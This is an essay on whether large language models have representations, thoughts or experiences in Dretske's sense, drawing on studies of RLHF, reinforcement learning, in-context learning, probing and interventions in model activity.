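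Williams distinguishes a model's task from the means it uses to perform it. In his example, Poland moves its capital to Kraków, hardly anyone has heard, and a model still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to give true answers, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Williams follows Shea in holding that a model's training history determines its task, so a model that has only learned to predict text has succeeded. Such a model might still use an accurate internal record of capitals to predict text, for example if it has to imitate someone who is bad at geography.

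Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued in 2023 that the further stage of training can give a model functions concerning the world. According to Grindrod, they reason that when people mark answers as true or false, training pushes the model to match its output to the facts. Williams agrees, since training at this stage can make an answer less likely because it is false.

When a model is trained on human ratings, the raters reward answers they believe. If they think Sydney is the capital of Australia, they will reward "Sydney". The truth therefore influences the model only through its influence on the raters. Raters' beliefs about capitals are mostly true, so a state in the model could acquire the function of indicating the actual capital. On questions that raters often get wrong, a state is more likely to acquire the function of indicating what they will approve.

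Grindrod objects instead that the rating stage is a small addition to a system whose impressive abilities come mostly from predicting text. He finds it odd that such a minor procedure should make the difference between meaning and no meaning. His description reasonably fit many models in 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a model, R1-Zero, that it had trained further by reinforcement on problems whose answers a program could check. Its success rate on a set of difficult mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had used the required format, not on human ratings.

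However, Yang Yue and colleagues found later that year that models without this kind of training could solve as many problems, or more, if they had enough attempts at each. Reinforcement mainly made the models more likely to use solutions they could already produce. This weakens the case that reinforcement creates new abilities, but makes the process look more like recruitment. In the rat, too, training connected an existing indicator to an existing movement because the combination worked.

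On Dretske's theory, a stage of training can matter even if it is small. A few hundred rewarded lever presses are a tiny part of what shaped a rat's brain, yet for Dretske they give a state in that brain a belief-like role it didn't have before. Grindrod's point has more force against theories that use functions to explain why language models are so capable.

Grindrod concludes that we should ask instead whether the words a model produces have meaning. On Millikan's theory of language, a word has its function because earlier uses of it helped speakers and hearers, and a new use inherits that function if the earlier uses help explain it. Grindrod thinks a model's words meet this condition because the model learned from a long record of people using words for their purposes, unlike the marks of an ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand. The model's words could have meaning even if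 no state inside the model represented anything in Dretske's sense, just as the words in a printed book have meaning although the book has no thoughts.

### Learning within a conversation

A model whose weights no longer change can still pick up a task from examples. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed the language model GPT-3 small grids of 0s containing a single 1, each labeled with a word for the 1's position. From a few examples, it could label new grids, including grids of other sizes. It could also do this when they rotated the grids, so that "left" no longer had its usual meaning and only the examples showed what the words meant.

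Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that such examples can give a model a function on the spot, because they set a standard of correctness other than predicting likely text. In Dretske's terms, the examples may be structuring causes or just part of what triggers the answer, depending on what counts as the system. If the system is only the fixed weights, the examples are further input, like extra digits typed into a calculator. But the model also stores internal results from earlier in the conversation, and these alter how it handles what comes next. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that a simple version of the networks behind chatbots can use these results to do the equivalent of a step of gradient descent. If the stored results are part of the system, the examples restructure it for as long as the conversation lasts.

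The temporary nature of the change isn't a strong objection, because an insect that learns something and dies the next day has still learned it. A more serious objection is that the examples show the model what to do but don't reward anything it has done. A conversation in which the user tries each suggestion and reports whether it worked is more like the rat's training. If the model then makes one kind of suggestion more often because that kind succeeded, the success helps to explain what it does next, and Dretske has some reason to say that one of the model's temporary states has acquired a function.

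### What evidence would show

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables the system to deal with the feature robustly, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Yetman means mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and any amount above zero is enough. Dretske would demand more, because his notion of information is stricter and he also requires the state to have the right history. Showing that a trained network meets his conditions therefore takes evidence of indication, control and recruitment.

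Researchers look for indication by decoding, which means recording a network's internal activity and training a second, usually much simpler network, called a probe, to predict some fact from it. In the best-known case, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. From the network's activity, a probe could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

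Dretske's argument about joint probabilities applies to the error rate of 1.7% for each square. If errors on different squares were independent, the probe would get the whole board right only about a third of the time, since 0.983⁶⁴ is about 0.33. Some of the errors may come from the probe rather than the network. Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard extended the experiment to seven language models in 2025 and reported accuracies of up to 99%. The octopus's problem doesn't arise in Othello, because a list of moves determines where every piece is, whereas a list of sentences about Poland doesn't determine what its capital is. So a state that depends reliably on the moves can indicate the position on the board even by a strict standard.

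One weakness of decoding is that it can find correlations that arise by chance. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 paper in which Gröger and colleagues proved that larger models have more chance correlations between their activity and whatever a researcher is looking for. If someone checks 10,000 internal states with a test that gives a false positive once in 1,000 tries, about ten will pass by chance. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this effect, much of the reported similarity between different large models disappeared.

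The other weakness is that a network may not use what a probe can find. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of the eye. Signals from the retina carry the information that a certain object is in view, but the brain has to transform them a good deal before it can act on that information. A simple probe shows that information is present in a form that later stages could easily use, but not that they use it.

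To find out whether a state controls what a network does, researchers change the state and see how the network responds. Li and colleagues altered the activity that seemed to stand for a piece in Othello, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Williams describes a study of language models in which Jack Merullo and colleagues found that when a model named the capital of Poland, one stage of its processing added a certain pattern to its activity. They added the same pattern while the model was processing other countries, and its answer became "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. The intervention often raised the capital's ranking among possible answers without making it the answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

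In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did a similar experiment with a question that needs two steps, asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that seemed to stand for Texas. When they replaced it with activity that stood for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence that the activity controls the answer as an intermediate step.

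A language model's activity might represent Texas or only the way people use the word "Texas", and Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish such cases. Canberra is Australia's capital, but "Australia" probably occurs more often near "Sydney", so the facts about capitals differ from the statistics of words. An experimenter could adjust a model's activity to fit the facts more closely, then to fit the word statistics more closely, and compare the effects on its success. For a model that has only learned to predict text, success would have to mean giving probable answers. Yida Chen and colleagues disturbed two such models' internal record of where cities are, but Williams notes that they counted only how often the models named the right country.

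Recruitment is the hardest condition to test, because no study of a finished network can establish it. A trained network and a randomly generated file that happened to contain the same weights would give the same results under every probe and intervention. Researchers need to watch the training or repeat it under different conditions.

Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network as it learned a form of addition in which numbers wrap round, as hours do on a clock. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the network first memorised the answers it had seen, so it got all of those right but did poorly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples it did well on new sums too, because it had developed a method that places the numbers on a circle. It later lost the memorised answers.

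In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues combined all three kinds of evidence for a reinforcement learner. Their network played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Probes of its activity could identify which way it would later push the boxes, and altering that activity changed the route the network took. During training, these internal plans appeared at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra time to compute before moving.

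This is close to what Dretske's theory requires, but the timing doesn't show that the states gained control because of what they indicated. Researchers could test this by adapting Rescorla's experiment. They could train several copies of a network on games that differ in how well a certain feature predicts success, then measure how strongly the state that responds to the feature controls the moves. If control rises and falls with how well the feature predicts success, that predictive relation helps to explain the control. This would be much easier with networks than with rats, because researchers can give every copy the same starting weights and record every change to them.

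### Whether a trained machine would have experiences

A robot with a camera seemed to fail Dretske's test for experience because its makers gave the camera its function. But they don't give functions to most of the internal states that process the camera's images. In a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs, for example, the early layers often come to respond to edges and the later ones to parts of objects, without anyone designing them to.

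Whether these states could be experiences depends on how we classify training.

| If training is a kind of … | Thoughts | Experiences |
|---|---|---|
| design | None | None |
| learning | Possible | None |
| evolution, with learning afterwards | Possible, through the later learning | Possible, if that learning can use the states |

If training is learning, the machine could have thoughts without experiences. But its edge detectors would also have acquired natural functions, so by Dretske's definition they would be thoughts or parts of thoughts, even though states that play the same role in an animal belong to perception. This is because Dretske classifies states by where their functions came from, and in such a network the states that resemble perception and those that resemble thought both get their functions from the same training.

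If the first long stage of training counts as the machine's evolution, it gives the early layers systemic functions, and learning in the world afterwards gives later states acquired functions. A robot with this history would then meet Dretske's conditions for experience. The comparison has some merit, because the first stage equips the machine with general ways of sorting its input, as evolution equipped animals, and many different machines can start from the same trained weights. But this stage is also part of the history of one set of weights, which is why it seemed right to call it learning.

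Even on this view, a model that has met only text would not experience colours. Williams describes work by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who found that language models tend to produce similar patterns of activity in response to words for similar colours. Goldstein and Levinstein connect this with David Rosenthal's theory that the qualities of experience form a space of similarities, and think language models may meet that condition. But Dretske requires the states to have the function of indicating colours, and training on words gave these states their role. If they were experiences at all, he would have to say that their qualities were properties of text, which is hard to make sense of.

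A model's statements about itself would not help to decide the matter. In another study in 2025, Lindsey added patterns associated with particular concepts to models' internal activity and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The most successful model detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. If this is knowledge of its own states, Dretske would classify it as acquired representation, like a person's knowledge that she is having an experience of red. A machine could have such representations of its own thoughts, but they would show that it had experiences only if some of the states they represented had systemic functions.

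Suppose two companies make robots with identical weights and cameras. One trained its network in a single long run. The other bred many generations of networks, keeping those that did best on visual tasks, and then let the winner learn for a month. Such a match is extremely improbable, but on Dretske's theory the second robot could see a green lamp and the first could only think about it. Anyone who accepts what Dretske says about Swampman has to accept this too. It is harder to believe, because both robots have a history of successful use, and the theory makes whether a robot can see depend on how engineers organised that history.
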